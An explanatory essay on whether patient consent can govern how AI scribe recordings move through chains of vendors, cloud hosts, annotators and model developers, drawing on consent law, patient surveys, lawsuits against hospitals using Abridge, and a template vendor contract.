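# Individual Consent and Patient Data in Clinical AI Vendor Chains

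## Consent and the path of patient data through an AI vendor chain

Informed consent is the permission a patient gives for a treatment, a study or a use of personal data after learning what it involves. The practice developed in medicine mainly for things that clinicians do to bodies, such as operations and drug trials. Hospitals and researchers now also ask for consent to use information, and clinical artificial intelligence (AI) has greatly expanded what that request covers. An AI scribe, for example, records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the clinical note from it. Hospitals usually buy such tools from a vendor, which often rents computing power and a language model from other companies and may pay further firms to check transcripts or prepare data for its next product. The hospital, the vendor and every other company that handles the data or builds on it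 form a vendor chain.

A patient normally gives consent once, in person. Whether that consent can cover what a whole chain of companies does with her data depends on what valid consent requires, which both medicine and data protection law define fairly exactly.

### What makes consent valid

Medical ethics usually divides valid consent into four elements: the clinician or researcher discloses what will happen and what the risks are, the patient understands this, she decides voluntarily, without pressure or deceit, and she explicitly authorizes the act rather than just not objecting. Most of these elements were already in the Nuremberg Code of 1947, the statement on human experiments that came out of the trial of Nazi doctors. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, quote its requirement that the subject have "free power of choice"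 and know enough to reach "an understanding and enlightened decision".

Wiertz and Boldt give reasons why consent should matter as much for reading patients' records as for procedures that can injure the body. Health information can reach an insurer or employer and harm the patient that way. Even without such harm, the research may serve ends that the patient rejects, or she may regard the use as an intrusion.

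Data protection law adopted most elements of medical consent and spelled out two more requirements, that consent be specific and that people be able to withdraw it. Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes (EUR-Lex), so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count.

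The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains what makes consent "specific" in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). The controller (the body that decides why and how data are used) must choose a purpose before it asks for consent, and offer a separate choice for each purpose. If it later wants the data for something else, it must ask again or find another lawful ground. In one example, a cable network's subscribers agreed to film recommendations based on their viewing. Their consent does not cover the network later letting outside companies use the same data to target advertising. A purpose described only as "future research" is usually too vague.

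People must be able to withdraw consent at any time without being disadvantaged. In another of the EDPB's examples, a user of a lifestyle app withdraws consent for the app to read the phone's motion sensor, which the app never needed, and finds that the app now works only to a limited extent. The regulators conclude that the consent was never valid and that the company must delete the movement data.

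### Permission, legal basis and control

People use "consent" to mean a moral permission, a legal basis or a means of control, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion about patient data.

Consent can morally permit an act that would otherwise wrong the patient. It is also one of six legal bases on which an organisation may process personal data under the GDPR. The others include a legal obligation, a public task and the organisation's legitimate interests. Health data need a further justification, and explicit consent is again only one of the options.

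In clinical trials, consent in the moral sense can differ greatly from consent in the legal sense. EU rules require every participant's informed consent. According to EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, the EU authorities regard this as consent "in an ethical sense" to taking part in the trial, and consider GDPR consent the wrong legal basis for processing the research data in most cases. WSGR Data Advisor (2019), a law firm's privacy blog, concludes that patients should still sign the consent form when the processing of their data rests on another legal basis. In draft guidelines on scientific research, the EDPB (2026) also treats consent as one route among others. A controller may rely on EU or national law that authorises a research use of health data, and can ask for explicit consent if there is no such law.

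American law relies even less on patient consent in ordinary care. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital generally needs a patient's authorization only for purposes beyond treatment, payment and its own health care operations, according to Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care*, a law firm's guide for digital health companies. A patient's consent to an AI scribe may therefore matter a great deal morally but make no difference under HIPAA. Some states separately require consent to the recording itself.

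The EDPB describes properly obtained consent as a tool that gives people control over whether an organisation processes their data, and calls that control "illusory" when the consent doesn't meet the requirements. Wiertz and Boldt add that this control matters even where the law provides an alternative to consent, because consent lets people learn what a project is for, compare it with their own values, and adopt its purposes as their own if they wish. But a patient can give morally sound permission, on a form that would satisfy any regulator, and still have no control over her recording if the company that holds it never learned what she chose.

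### Five conditions

For consent to govern data along a vendor chain, then, five things have to be true.

1. Understanding: the patient knows, in terms she can follow, what data the companies will use, for what, and with what risks.
2. A real choice: she can refuse, and refuse one use while accepting another, without losing care or getting worse care.
3. Specificity: her agreement is to definite purposes, and a new purpose needs a new agreement.
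4. Transmission: her choice reaches every holder of the data and binds each of them.
5. Effective withdrawal: when she changes her mind, the uses she has withdrawn from actually stop, wherever the data are by then.

Unlike the other elements, transmission appears in neither the four medical elements nor the GDPR's definition of consent. The older medical setting hardly needed it, because the surgeon who asks for consent is usually the person who will operate, or a close colleague, so a refusal is unlikely to get lost. Data protection law only partly addresses transmission. The EDPB requires a consent request to name every controller that will rely on the consent. The request need not name processors, the companies that handle data on a controller's instructions, although the controller must list recipients or categories of recipients in its privacy information. A valid consent request can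 therefore leave out most of the companies in a chain.

Many acceptable uses of health data would fail these conditions. A hospital does not need a patient's consent to report an infectious disease to the authorities, for example. When a use fails a condition, consent does not govern it. Whether something else does, or should, is a separate question.

### The roles in law

HIPAA applies to protected health information (PHI), which is health information that identifies a person or could reasonably be used to identify one, with a few exceptions such as school records. *§ 160.103 Definitions*, in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, lists the covered entities that HIPAA binds directly: health plans, clearinghouses that convert health data between formats, and providers that send health information electronically in standard transactions such as insurance claims. A company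 that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI for a covered entity is a business associate, and so is a subcontractor that does the same for the business associate. The law firm ZwillGen (2016) reported US health department guidance that a cloud host storing encrypted PHI is a business associate even if it has no key to read the data. A business associate may handle PHI only under a contract called a business associate agreement (BAA).

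In the EU, whoever decides the purposes for which personal data is processed is a controller. For an AI scribe, the hospital would normally be the controller and the vendor its processor; a company that the vendor engages in turn is a sub-processor. A vendor that decides on its own account to train a new product on the recordings becomes a controller, because it has chosen a purpose for the data.

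### One recording and where it goes

Suppose a doctor at a hospital clinic asks a patient whether an AI scribe may take notes. She agrees, but on the form she refuses to let the recording be used to train commercial models. Some months later she withdraws her consent entirely. The note is for her own care, but training a product would be a secondary use, which means any use of health data other than for the care of the patient it came from.

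A long version of the chain would look like this.

| Holder | What it has | The patient's dealings with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The final note, the form with her choices, perhaps the audio for a while | Direct: her own doctor asked her |
| Scribe vendor | Audio, transcript, draft note, the doctor's corrections | At most a name on a form |
| Cloud host | Stored copies of the vendor's files | None |
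| Model provider | The text or audio that the vendor sends for processing, possibly logs | None |
| Annotation contractor | Transcripts or clips that its staff read, summarise and label | None |
| Owner of a de-identified dataset | Her transcript without her name, among many others | None, and it may be unable to tell which transcript is hers |
| Developer of the trained model | Numerical parameters adjusted on that dataset | None |
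| The model's later customers | Use of a product | None |

She has met the first of these eight, the recording, but has less control over it than she might expect. She decides whether to allow it, yet she may never be able to hear it. UCSF Health, a California hospital system, tells patients that the scribe's recording is a temporary aid outside the official medical record and that they cannot have a copy. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge took a similar view in one of the first American rulings on the question, finding that exam-room audio serves administrative purposes and is akin to handwritten notes.

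The vendor soon derives several other records from the recording. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, its scribe service HealthScribe transcribes the audio, identifies who is speaking, divides the transcript into parts such as small talk and treatment plan, extracts medical terms, writes summaries for the sections of the note, and links each sentence of the note to the dialogue behind it. Deleting the audio leaves these records in place, so anyone who wants to honour a withdrawal of consent has to find them too.

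The next two holders of the data can't be seen from the clinic, but some vendors publish lists of them. Aduvera's *Subprocessors* has four entries as of April 2026, and the entry for Google's cloud covers patient names, transcripts, generated notes and temporary audio uploads. Psynth's *Subprocessors* lists model providers that receive PHI directly, including Anthropic and Google (for its Gemini models).

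A patient who agreed to have a computer take notes may be surprised that vendors also use human annotators. Nuance's *Sub-processor list*, dated March 2025, names eight companies for the scribe DAX Copilot. Most handle things like support tickets, user emails and surveys. Two, iMerit and Centific, provide "document summarization of conversations and annotation services for DAX Research", and for American data the locations include India. The word "research" suggests that this work is meant to improve the product and has little to do with the individual patient's note, although the list does not confirm this. The wording for the dictation app Dragon Anywhere is plainer. Microsoft, Nuance's parent company, annotates and analyses data to "develop, train, tune, enhance and improve" the speech recognition.

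The patient's consent can reasonably cover a cloud host and a model, because the vendor needs both to produce her note. The vendor doesn't need a training dataset for that, so her refusal ought to take effect somewhere around the point where her data would enter one. Annotation is harder to classify, because the same contractor might check the accuracy of her note one day and label examples for the next model the day after.

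In a US federal lawsuit, families of patients at Dayton Children's Hospital accuse it of letting the scribe vendor Abridge take recordings of visits to Abridge's servers and use them to improve its products, without proper consent from the parents (Van Alstin, *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, November 2026). The parent who first sued also claims that nobody mentioned the tool was on. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

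If the vendor or a partner removes names and other identifying details, the transcript can fall outside the definition of PHI, and the next holder may have no HIPAA duties to the patient. A developer can then train a model on the transcript along with many others. Foley & Lardner report that many AI scribes are retrained on real-world data, including earlier encounters and notes that clinicians have edited. A hospital in another country that later buys the product receives software that works slightly differently because the patient's visit was among thousands in the training data, but it does not receive the recording or transcript.

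Real chains vary a lot. Some vendors bar training on customer data by contract, and if everyone keeps to the contract, patient data never reach the training dataset. In HealthScribe's case, a single company can supply the transcription, the storage and the language model, so three rows of the table become one. A hospital has to find out which kind of chain it is buying. *Privacy before procurement*, an opinion piece by Khan, the privacy director of a Californian disability charity, suggests asking whether a scribe vendor receives the whole conversation or only a transcript, whether its staff can listen to recordings, whether the data are used to train another model, and which subcontractors take part. The answers also go out of date. Khan warns that the product a hospital approves today may not be the one it is using in six months, and a consent form the patient has already signed will not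 reflect later changes.

### What biobanks ran into first

Medical research faced part of this problem well before AI scribes existed. Traditionally, each consent covered one study, and researchers explained its aims, methods and risks before the participant decided. Biobanks, which store blood, tissue and associated health data for later research, could not work this way because nobody had yet designed the studies when donors gave their samples. A biobank could in principle ask every donor for consent to each new study, but Wiertz and Boldt call this impractical and burdensome, and sometimes impossible.

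In response, ethicists proposed other models, such as broad, tiered, dynamic and meta consent, which differ in how much a donor decides at the start and how much later. EU law partly accommodates them. A recital of the GDPR would let people consent to certain areas of research, because researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect data. When it announced its 2026 draft guidelines, the EDPB accepted broad consent in such cases if researchers add safeguards to make up for the missing detail. This allowance is for scientific research, and a company building a commercial scribe may not qualify.

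AI development has the same difficulty with purposes. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who agrees to research on managing diabetes and whose data are then used to train algorithms for unrelated conditions, or commercial products. But a biobank donor usually knows which institution has the sample, and researchers must apply there to use it. The patient in the clinic has no single institution that controls access to her data. Nobody can tell her what models a vendor will want to build in three years, and by then other companies may also have her words.

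## What patients are told and whether they can act on it

Most patients who encounter an AI scribe hear about it from their own clinician at the start of a visit. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) reviewed health systems' public documents and found that the most common method was asking for spoken approval in the room, followed by written forms. In their materials, vendors mostly left consent to the hospital. A doctor with little time therefore has to explain an arrangement between companies to a patient who must answer on the spot.

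### Why notices fail even careful readers

Privacy scholars identified the problems with this kind of request long before hospitals bought AI scribes, mostly by studying websites. Websites usually rely on notice and consent, in which a company describes what it does with data and the user accepts or goes elsewhere. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) divides the failings of this arrangement into cognitive and structural ones. The cognitive failings are that people skip the notice, read it without understanding it, understand it but lack the background to judge the risk, or judge badly because of how the company framed the choice.

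Even a careful, well-informed reader could not overcome the structural failings of consent. There are too many organisations to keep track of. Harm often comes from combining data that different organisations collected at different times, so no single decision looks dangerous when it is made. The benefit of agreeing is also immediate, while any harm is uncertain and may be years away. A patient may know whether she minds a computer hearing about her knee, but she cannot tell what the transcript will reveal once somebody combines it with records of her pharmacy purchases.

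A law that takes these decisions away from people by forbidding a use outright also overrides those who understood the use and wanted it. Solove called this the consent dilemma, and in later work he instead proposed putting duties on the companies that rely on weak consent.

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor (2008) calculated from the policies of 75 popular websites that an average policy takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. An American who read, once a year, the policy of every site she visited would spend roughly 200 hours a year doing so.

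A similar estimate can be made for a hospital. Suppose it uses 20 AI tools, and each vendor engages eight sub-processors, the number Nuance lists for its scribe. If every vendor and sub-processor has its own notice, a patient would have 20 × (1 + 8) = 180 notices to read. At ten minutes each, that would take 30 hours. The 20 tools are an assumption, and few patients would encounter them all, but the estimate also leaves out the sub-processors' own suppliers and the extra reading each time a list changes.

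A summary would spare patients the 30 hours, but it tends to leave out what they need to know. In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) call this problem the transparency paradox. A notice that includes the details that matter is too long or too technical to understand, and simplifying it enough to be understood removes those details. For example, the sentence "We share your information with trusted partners to provide and improve our services" is easy to read, but it is equally true of a vendor whose cloud host stores encrypted files and a vendor whose contractors read transcripts to build the next product. A patient might accept the first and refuse the second, but can't tell from the summary which one applies.

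Barocas and Nissenbaum also point out that when a minority of people disclose something about themselves, a company can often infer the same kind of information about everyone else, including those who refused to disclose it. The American retailer Target studied what women on its registry for expectant mothers bought, and learned to spot pregnancy among customers who had told it nothing. In medicine, a developer could train a model on recordings from patients who consented, to find speech patterns associated with early dementia. A hospital could then run the model on patients who had refused to contribute.

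In that case, refusing still keeps the patient's own words out of the dataset, which may be all she wanted, but it doesn't limit what others can infer about her. Patients also reveal information about their relatives more directly, by talking about them in the exam room. A woman who agrees to a scribe and mentions her sister's breast cancer has sent the vendor a fact about her sister, whom nobody asked for consent.

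### What patients agree to when they hear more

Lawrence and her colleagues tested how much the content of the explanation matters. They worked at NYU Langone, a large academic health system in New York, during a 2024 pilot of AI scribes. Eighteen of the 34 clinicians they invited took part. The researchers watched them introduce the tool to patients and interviewed the clinicians afterwards. Another 103 NYU Langone patients, who said they had already had a visit with such a tool, were paid $30 to complete a 60-minute survey through Dscout, a commercial research app.

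The survey gave the same 103 patients two versions of a consent request. With basic information about the technology, 84 (81.6%) agreed. When the request added details of the AI features, the data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55.3%) agreed, about a third fewer than before. Because the longer version added these details together, it is unclear which of them put people off. Some respondents may also have taken the extra detail itself as a warning.

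When asked directly about the vendor, 61 of the 103 patients (59.2%) did not want it to have their data. Yet 84 had agreed to the tool, so at least 42 (84 + 61 − 103) must have accepted the scribe and rejected the vendor, even though a cloud-based scribe cannot write a note unless the vendor receives the recording. Some of them may have understood "sharing" to mean something beyond running the service, such as selling the data. Others had probably pictured a tool that involved no outside company. Even with the fuller explanation, at least 15 patients gave both answers, by the same calculation.

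Patients wanted fairly few facts. Nearly all rated three as important to their decision: how the hospital or vendor would use the audio (96.1%), where it would go (96.1%) and who could access it (98.1%). But clinicians often couldn't supply these facts, and many were unsure how the vendor stored or secured the data. One internist was uncomfortable to learn from the product team that it would keep the material for up to a year and study transcripts to improve the technology, details that patients would not have heard unless their doctor had asked.

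Refusing was also difficult, even though consent was described as voluntary. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one physician asked the researchers. Another complained that explaining the tool wasted limited visit time, and a third found that asking for consent made some patients suspicious. Some clinicians went by gut feeling and used the scribe only with patients they thought wouldn't mind it. This spares a few people an awkward conversation but replaces the patient's decision with the doctor's guess.

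Patients who feel unable to refuse can still protect themselves by saying less. Of the respondents, 35.0% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if a scribe was recording, 40.8% about sexual health, and 51.5% about illegal activity. If people behave as they predicted, some patients who consent are withholding information, which may harm their care.

Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. The sample was small, came from a single health system and included only English speakers, and more than four in five of the patients had a college or postgraduate education. They had volunteered through a research app, and part of the survey asked about hypothetical situations, with no doctor waiting for an answer. The precise percentages are therefore weak evidence about American patients in general. The drop between the two requests is more informative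 than either figure alone, because the same people responded to both.

The University of California, Davis surveyed a much larger group shortly before it introduced a scribe in early 2024, and got a warmer response. Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, in *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, report that 48% of 1,893 primary care patients expected the tool to improve their visits, 33% were neutral and 19% expected it to make them worse. In written comments about their concerns, patients mentioned accuracy (39%) far more often than privacy (15%). But the survey invitation described only a phone-like device that listens and "automatically creates notes in the system". It said that physicians would review the notes and that staff would inform patients, and did not mention a vendor, a server or any later use. Respondents were told roughly what a hurried doctor would tell a patient,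 so their optimism is more comparable to NYU's 81.6% than to its 55.3%.

The Davis sample was skewed too. About one in five patients who got the survey completed it, and 87% of those respondents were over 50, compared with fewer than half of the system's clinic patients. The age skew may have made the results look more favourable, since the youngest adults were the most sceptical. Among those aged 18 to 30, 31% expected a negative effect, although only 64 people in that group replied.

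*Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) reports a survey of 55 people in the waiting room of a British hospital fracture clinic. Six of them (10.9%) said they understood this kind of AI very well. The largest group, 43.6%, wanted the clinic to ask for consent every time it used the tool, while 10.9% were content to agree once for all future visits and 21.8% preferred that doctors not use it at all. Almost a quarter would rather not be told about it. Asked what would make them more comfortable, 41.8% cited assurances about data protection and 18.2% cited a clear consent process. With so few respondents the exact figures are imprecise, but at least some of these patients seem to care more about what happens to the recording than about how the clinic asks for consent.

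In routine care at Kaiser Permanente in California, however, fewer than 0.5% of patients refused, over more than 2.5 million uses, when staff gave standard notice by a sign or a spoken explanation, according to a study that Lawrence and colleagues cite. Supporters of scribes can fairly read this as broad acceptance, and many patients surely prefer a doctor who looks at them instead of at a keyboard. But patients who missed the sign or didn't want to annoy their doctor would also be counted as not refusing. Since 18% of the New York patients declined even the short request when no doctor was present, the low refusal rate alone can't establish that patients understood and agreed.

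### The lawsuits over AI scribes

All these surveys assume that patients are told. Plaintiffs in four American lawsuits, all about Abridge's scribe, say they were not told, or not told enough.

The consent needed to record a conversation depends heavily on where it takes place. Federal wiretap law and most states allow any party to a conversation to record it. California and Pennsylvania require consent from everyone in the conversation, which in an exam room can include a spouse or carer as well as the patient.

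In the oldest of the four cases, Jose Saucedo learned from his own medical record that he had been recorded. De Marco reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* that Saucedo read the notes of a July 2025 appointment at a San Diego clinic and found a statement that he had been told about the recording and had consented. He says neither was true. According to the complaint, Abridge's software added such statements to charts automatically. When Saucedo contacted the clinic, it allegedly apologised, confirmed the recording and told him the file might stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

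Saucedo sued Sharp in a California state court in late November 2025, under the state's recording law and Confidentiality of Medical Information Act. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* describes the case as a proposed class action. According to the complaint, more than 100,000 patients were recorded. Saucedo wants damages, corrected records and a court order barring Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. ArcaMax reported that Sharp called patient safety and privacy its top priorities and said it could not comment on pending litigation.

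The alleged chart entry matters beyond this case because companies further down the chain never meet the patient and have only the record to show whether she consented. If software writes "consented" by default, the record looks the same whether she agreed, refused or was never asked.

Three patients brought the second case in federal court in California on 8 April 2026, against Sutter Health and two MemorialCare organisations. Their lawyers' filing, Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), makes five claims, under the two California statutes that Saucedo relies on, the Federal Wiretap Act, California's unfair competition law and the common-law wrong of intruding on someone's private affairs. The patients say they had no clear notice that an AI platform would record them or that their words would leave the clinic. Sutter has said it is aware of the lawsuit, according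 to Developments Today's *A fast-growing clinical AI tool faces a legal test*.

The complaint is much less definite about what happened to the recordings. The plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what is suspected but not yet proven, that Abridge's systems kept or processed them. They add that the handling "may involve" access for purposes such as troubleshooting, quality assurance and model improvement. So even patients with lawyers could not establish from outside who had handled the recordings, or why.

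Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the plaintiffs allege the violation occurred at the moment of recording, regardless of what happened to the data later, and that they did not sue Abridge. It also warns hospitals that complying with HIPAA is not a complete defence, because these claims rest on other statutes. HIPAA itself gives patients no right to sue.

Those other statutes set fixed damages, which makes the suits worth bringing even though the harm from a recording is hard to prove. A California patient can claim $5,000 for each unlawful recording, or three times her actual loss if that is more. She can also claim $1,000 for a negligent release of medical information without showing any loss. If Saucedo's estimate of 100,000 patients were right and a court counted one unlawful recording for each, Sharp would owe $500 million.

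The confidentiality claim may be weaker than the recording claim. California law generally forbids a provider from disclosing medical information without the patient's authorization, but it makes an exception for disclosures to companies that process medical data or do other administrative work for the provider. Sutter and Sharp could argue that a scribe vendor falls under this exception. That argument would be much stronger for a vendor that only writes notes than for one that also develops products from the recordings.

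The Pennsylvania case involves Allegheny Health Network, its parent Highmark Health, and Abridge. In early November, O'Brien (2026) described it in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* as recently filed and based on the state's wiretapping law.

The newest case, against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, deals more than the others with what happens after the visit, because the mother who sued objects to the alleged product development as well as to the recording. WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reported the 52-page complaint on 27 November. Van Alstin adds that the visits included mental health care. The mother wants the court to stop the hospital from using the tool and to award damages. The hospital denies wrongdoing and says its technology is secure and HIPAA-compliant. Ohio lets one party to a conversation record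 it, so recording without a family's agreement does not by itself break the state's recording law. The allegations about later use therefore matter more there than in California.

None of the four cases has produced a reported ruling on whether a hospital broke the law, and no judge appears to have certified a class. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a larger group, but a judge must first certify that they may represent it. The mother in the Dayton case has most likely only filed it as a class action, although Van Alstin writes that it "has been awarded class-action status". WHIO had reported the case as a new filing two days earlier, and certification normally takes months of argument and evidence.

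Lawsuits over tracking software on medical websites give some idea of how judges might treat the wiretap claims, though their outcomes differ. Bloomberg Law's *ZoomCare Defeats Privacy Class Suit Over Use of Google Analytics* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Washington state dismissed a claim against a clinic chain, in part because federal law protects someone who is a party to the communication. A hospital could argue that the doctor in the room is also a party. In Pennsylvania, another court dismissed a state wiretap claim against a health system because the patients had not been specific enough, according to Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania court dismisses WESCA suit alleging use of analytics tools* (2026). But a federal judge in Illinois allowed patients to pursue federal and state wiretap claims against Veradigm, a health technology company they accuse of passing patient portal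 data to Google, according to Law360's *Veradigm Can't Shake Suit Over Patient Portal Data Tracking*. A judge may consider secretly recording a spoken consultation more serious than tracking patients online.

If the plaintiffs won every claim, hospitals would have to ask patients before recording them and keep a truthful record of their answers. That would be a real gain, and it needs no new theory of consent, since the plaintiffs mostly allege that nobody asked. The California patients can win without any court considering whether the hospital could have explained the whole vendor chain to them. The Dayton allegation about product development comes closer to that problem, because a hospital couldn't describe product development honestly without knowing what the vendor was going to develop.

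### What a better request could repair

Defenders of consent can reply that all this evidence comes from poorly made requests. Patients answered on the spot, after a few sentences of explanation, while their doctor looked at them, and hospitals could change each of these conditions. Lawrence and colleagues propose that the hospital explain the scribe before the visit, for instance through its patient portal, and that the clinician confirm the patient's choice in the room. The hospital would use the scribe only for patients who say yes, name the vendor and its responsibilities, explain the limits on withdrawing consent, and keep the request separate from the general consent to treatment. A patient might also accept the scribe for routine visits and refuse it for mental health appointments.

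Patients seem to want much of this. In the Davis survey, 43% wanted to be told about the scribe when they made the appointment, more than chose any other time. One New York patient suggested that the front desk ask, so that people don't feel pressured to say yes. A real opt-out is practical because the doctor can type the notes instead. One of the New York physicians left the tool off when a patient with a heavy accent asked whether it would understand him.

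The sum of 180 notices is a weaker objection to this proposal than it looks, too. The New York patients didn't ask for every sub-processor's privacy policy. They wanted to know how the vendor would use the audio, where it would go and who could get at it, and for some products a hospital could answer in a few lines:

> Company A will record this visit and draft the note. Company B stores the files for A. They delete the audio after 30 days, and neither may use it to develop products. If you say no, your doctor will type the note.

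If all of that is true, a patient who reads it at home and can refuse without consequences understands well what she is agreeing to and has a real choice. The transparency paradox hardly applies here, because there is little to leave out.

The answer changes if the vendor may also develop products from the transcripts. An honest notice need not be any longer:

> Company A may also remove your name and use the transcript to develop products it has not yet planned, with companies it has not yet chosen. It may later be unable to find and delete your transcript.

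This notice is in plain English that most adults could follow. They would learn from it that the hospital doesn't know where the data will go. Anyone who accepts is therefore agreeing to an open-ended arrangement rather than a definite purpose, and better wording can't change that because the missing facts don't exist yet. The clearer notice would still be worth having because it gives people good grounds to refuse, and the New York results suggest that a fair number would.

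Hospitals may hesitate to write a clear explanation because they buy AI scribes to save clinicians time, and a request that cuts agreement from 82% to 55% also reduces the time saved. The people who draft and deliver the explanation have a motive to keep it vague, even when they mean well. Lawmakers could set the wording instead. California already regulates the form of a medical authorization, including its type size, as Alston Privacy mentions. Required wording could make hospitals disclose whether a vendor trains models on recordings, though it would go out of date whenever the vendor changed its practices.

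Even with a better consent request, it is also hard to separate uses that the product combines. Many of the New York patients wanted the scribe without the vendor's involvement, which no form can offer while the vendor's servers write the note. A form could let patients agree to the use of their recordings for the note but refuse their use for product development. That refusal only has effect if the vendor's systems can handle each patient's recording differently and the hospital has the right to insist that they do.

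Extra time helps a patient who is deciding about one scribe. If the same hospital used the two-step process for 20 tools, it would send her 20 explanations and ask for 20 confirmations, which is a milder form of Solove's problem of scale. The hospital could bundle the tools into one request, but then she could no longer accept the scribe and refuse the rest. Neither approach would help the patient's sister, or the people a trained model can draw inferences about.

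A well-designed consent request can do much to reduce the pressure patients feel in the room and their ignorance of facts that the hospital knows. But it can't guarantee its own promises, because other companies have to keep them. When a notice says that nobody will use the recording to develop products, the patient is relying on the terms the vendor agreed to with the hospital and the terms the vendor's suppliers agreed to with the vendor.

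## What contracts pass down the chain

The patient signs none of the contracts along the vendor chain and will probably never see one, but they largely determine whether her refusal to let her data be used for commercial training reaches the vendors.

### HIPAA's route from hospital to subcontractor

HIPAA doesn't require a patient's authorization to use their information for treatment, payment or health care operations. An AI scribe fits easily within these purposes because clinicians need notes to treat patients and hospitals need them to send bills. "Operations" is a wide category that includes quality reviews, staff training, audits and general administration. HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, wrote in its coverage of a lawsuit over Abridge's scribe that the hospital must have a valid business associate agreement (BAA) with the company for the exemption to apply.

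HIPAA requires a contract between the hospital and the vendor, the BAA, rather than the patient's signature. The BAA must set out what the vendor may do with the PHI. With narrow exceptions, such as the vendor's own administration, it can't permit anything that HIPAA would forbid the hospital to do. The vendor must protect the data, report breaches, and return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if feasible. Before it passes PHI to a subcontractor, the vendor must get that company to accept the same restrictions in writing, and the subcontractor must do the same with the next company.

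HIPAA requires the hospital to sign a BAA only with the vendor it hires, not with the vendor's cloud host. The hospital also does not have to read the agreement between the vendor and the host. But since 2013, the US health department has been able to penalise business associates and their subcontractors directly, so they have a reason to comply even if no hospital checks.

This arrangement gives patients some protection, because each contract in the chain can narrow the permissions granted by the one above it but should never widen them. If the BAA bars the vendor from selling PHI, the cloud host can't sell it either. But a hospital and its vendor write one BAA for all the hospital's patients, usually before most of them have come in for care. An individual patient's wishes can be passed down the chain only if the first contract already includes a way to handle them.

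### Abridge's terms for government customers

Most contracts between hospitals and scribe vendors are private. Abridge's *Master Services Agreement* is a publicly available, undated template for US government bodies that provide health care, with a BAA attached. It is one example of what a hospital might sign. Abridge may offer private hospitals different terms, and other vendors write their own contracts, so the template isn't evidence of what most hospitals sign.

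Abridge uses outside suppliers for services such as hosting and cloud computing, and may give them access to customer data as far as the service requires. It must sign BAAs with them where the law calls for it. Abridge lists the suppliers that can access PHI on a web page for customers, which it updates "prior to, or promptly following" a change. The hospital agrees in advance that this page is sufficient notice, and the clause gives it no right to object to a change. A new supplier could therefore be handling recordings before the page lists it, and the hospital may only find out if an employee keeps checking.

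The contract requires the hospital to obtain the patient's consent, "to the extent required by applicable law", to collect her data with the tool, disclose them to Abridge, and let Abridge store and process them to provide its services. What the law requires depends on where the patient is. CTRC's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026), written by a telehealth resource centre for California physicians, tells them to get explicit consent, which can be verbal, before recording each encounter and to note it in the chart. In a state where one party to a conversation may record it, the same clause might not require the patient's consent at all.

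It makes sense for the hospital to ask for consent, since its staff meet the patient and Abridge's do not. But the hospital grants Abridge more uses of the data than it has to ask the patient about. The ownership clauses give Abridge a perpetual licence to use and retain customer data as necessary to "provide, improve and evaluate" its services, while the consent clause covers providing the services but not improving them. A hospital could therefore ask patients only about note-taking, fully meet its consent duty to Abridge, and still have licensed their recordings for improving the product.

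Under the licence, Abridge may not train AI models on customer data without written authorization from the federal agency's contracting officer, the official responsible for the purchase. This protects every patient, including those who would never have thought to refuse, but the officer can lift the ban for all of them without asking any of them. Because the clause refers to a federal official, Abridge probably wrote it for this version of the template, and a private hospital can't assume that its own contract has an equivalent.

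De-identified data are exempt from the ban. By placing an order, the hospital gives Abridge the right to de-identify its PHI, combine the result with data from other sources, and use it permanently for "improving and extending the Services". Abridge may also train models on it, but one clause limits this to models used solely in connection with customers' orders under the agreement, while another allows the much broader purpose of extending the services. If Abridge runs a single model for all its customers, public and private, it is unclear from the two clauses whether Abridge may train it on a government patient's de-identified transcript. Abridge may not transfer or sublicense the de-identified data, states that it does not sell them, and must take steps to prevent anyone from re-identifying patients.

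The BAA overrides the main agreement on most subjects, but the main agreement prevails where the two conflict about what Abridge may do with customer data. If a hospital's privacy officer struck the de-identification clause from the BAA, the natural place to narrow these rights, Abridge would still have the right to de-identify data under the main agreement. The parties can't override HIPAA itself this way, so the order matters for uses that HIPAA leaves to them, including de-identification. If Abridge agrees, the hospital can still narrow these rights in a statement of work, the document with the terms of a particular purchase, because it ranks above the main agreement.

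When the contract ends, Abridge must let the hospital retrieve its PHI and must then delete its own copy, but it may keep the de-identified data. The BAA gives no rights to third parties, so a patient could not sue Abridge for breaking it, even if the broken clause was meant to protect her. The hospital could sue, but its damages for a data protection breach would be capped at twice what it had paid for the affected services over the previous year.

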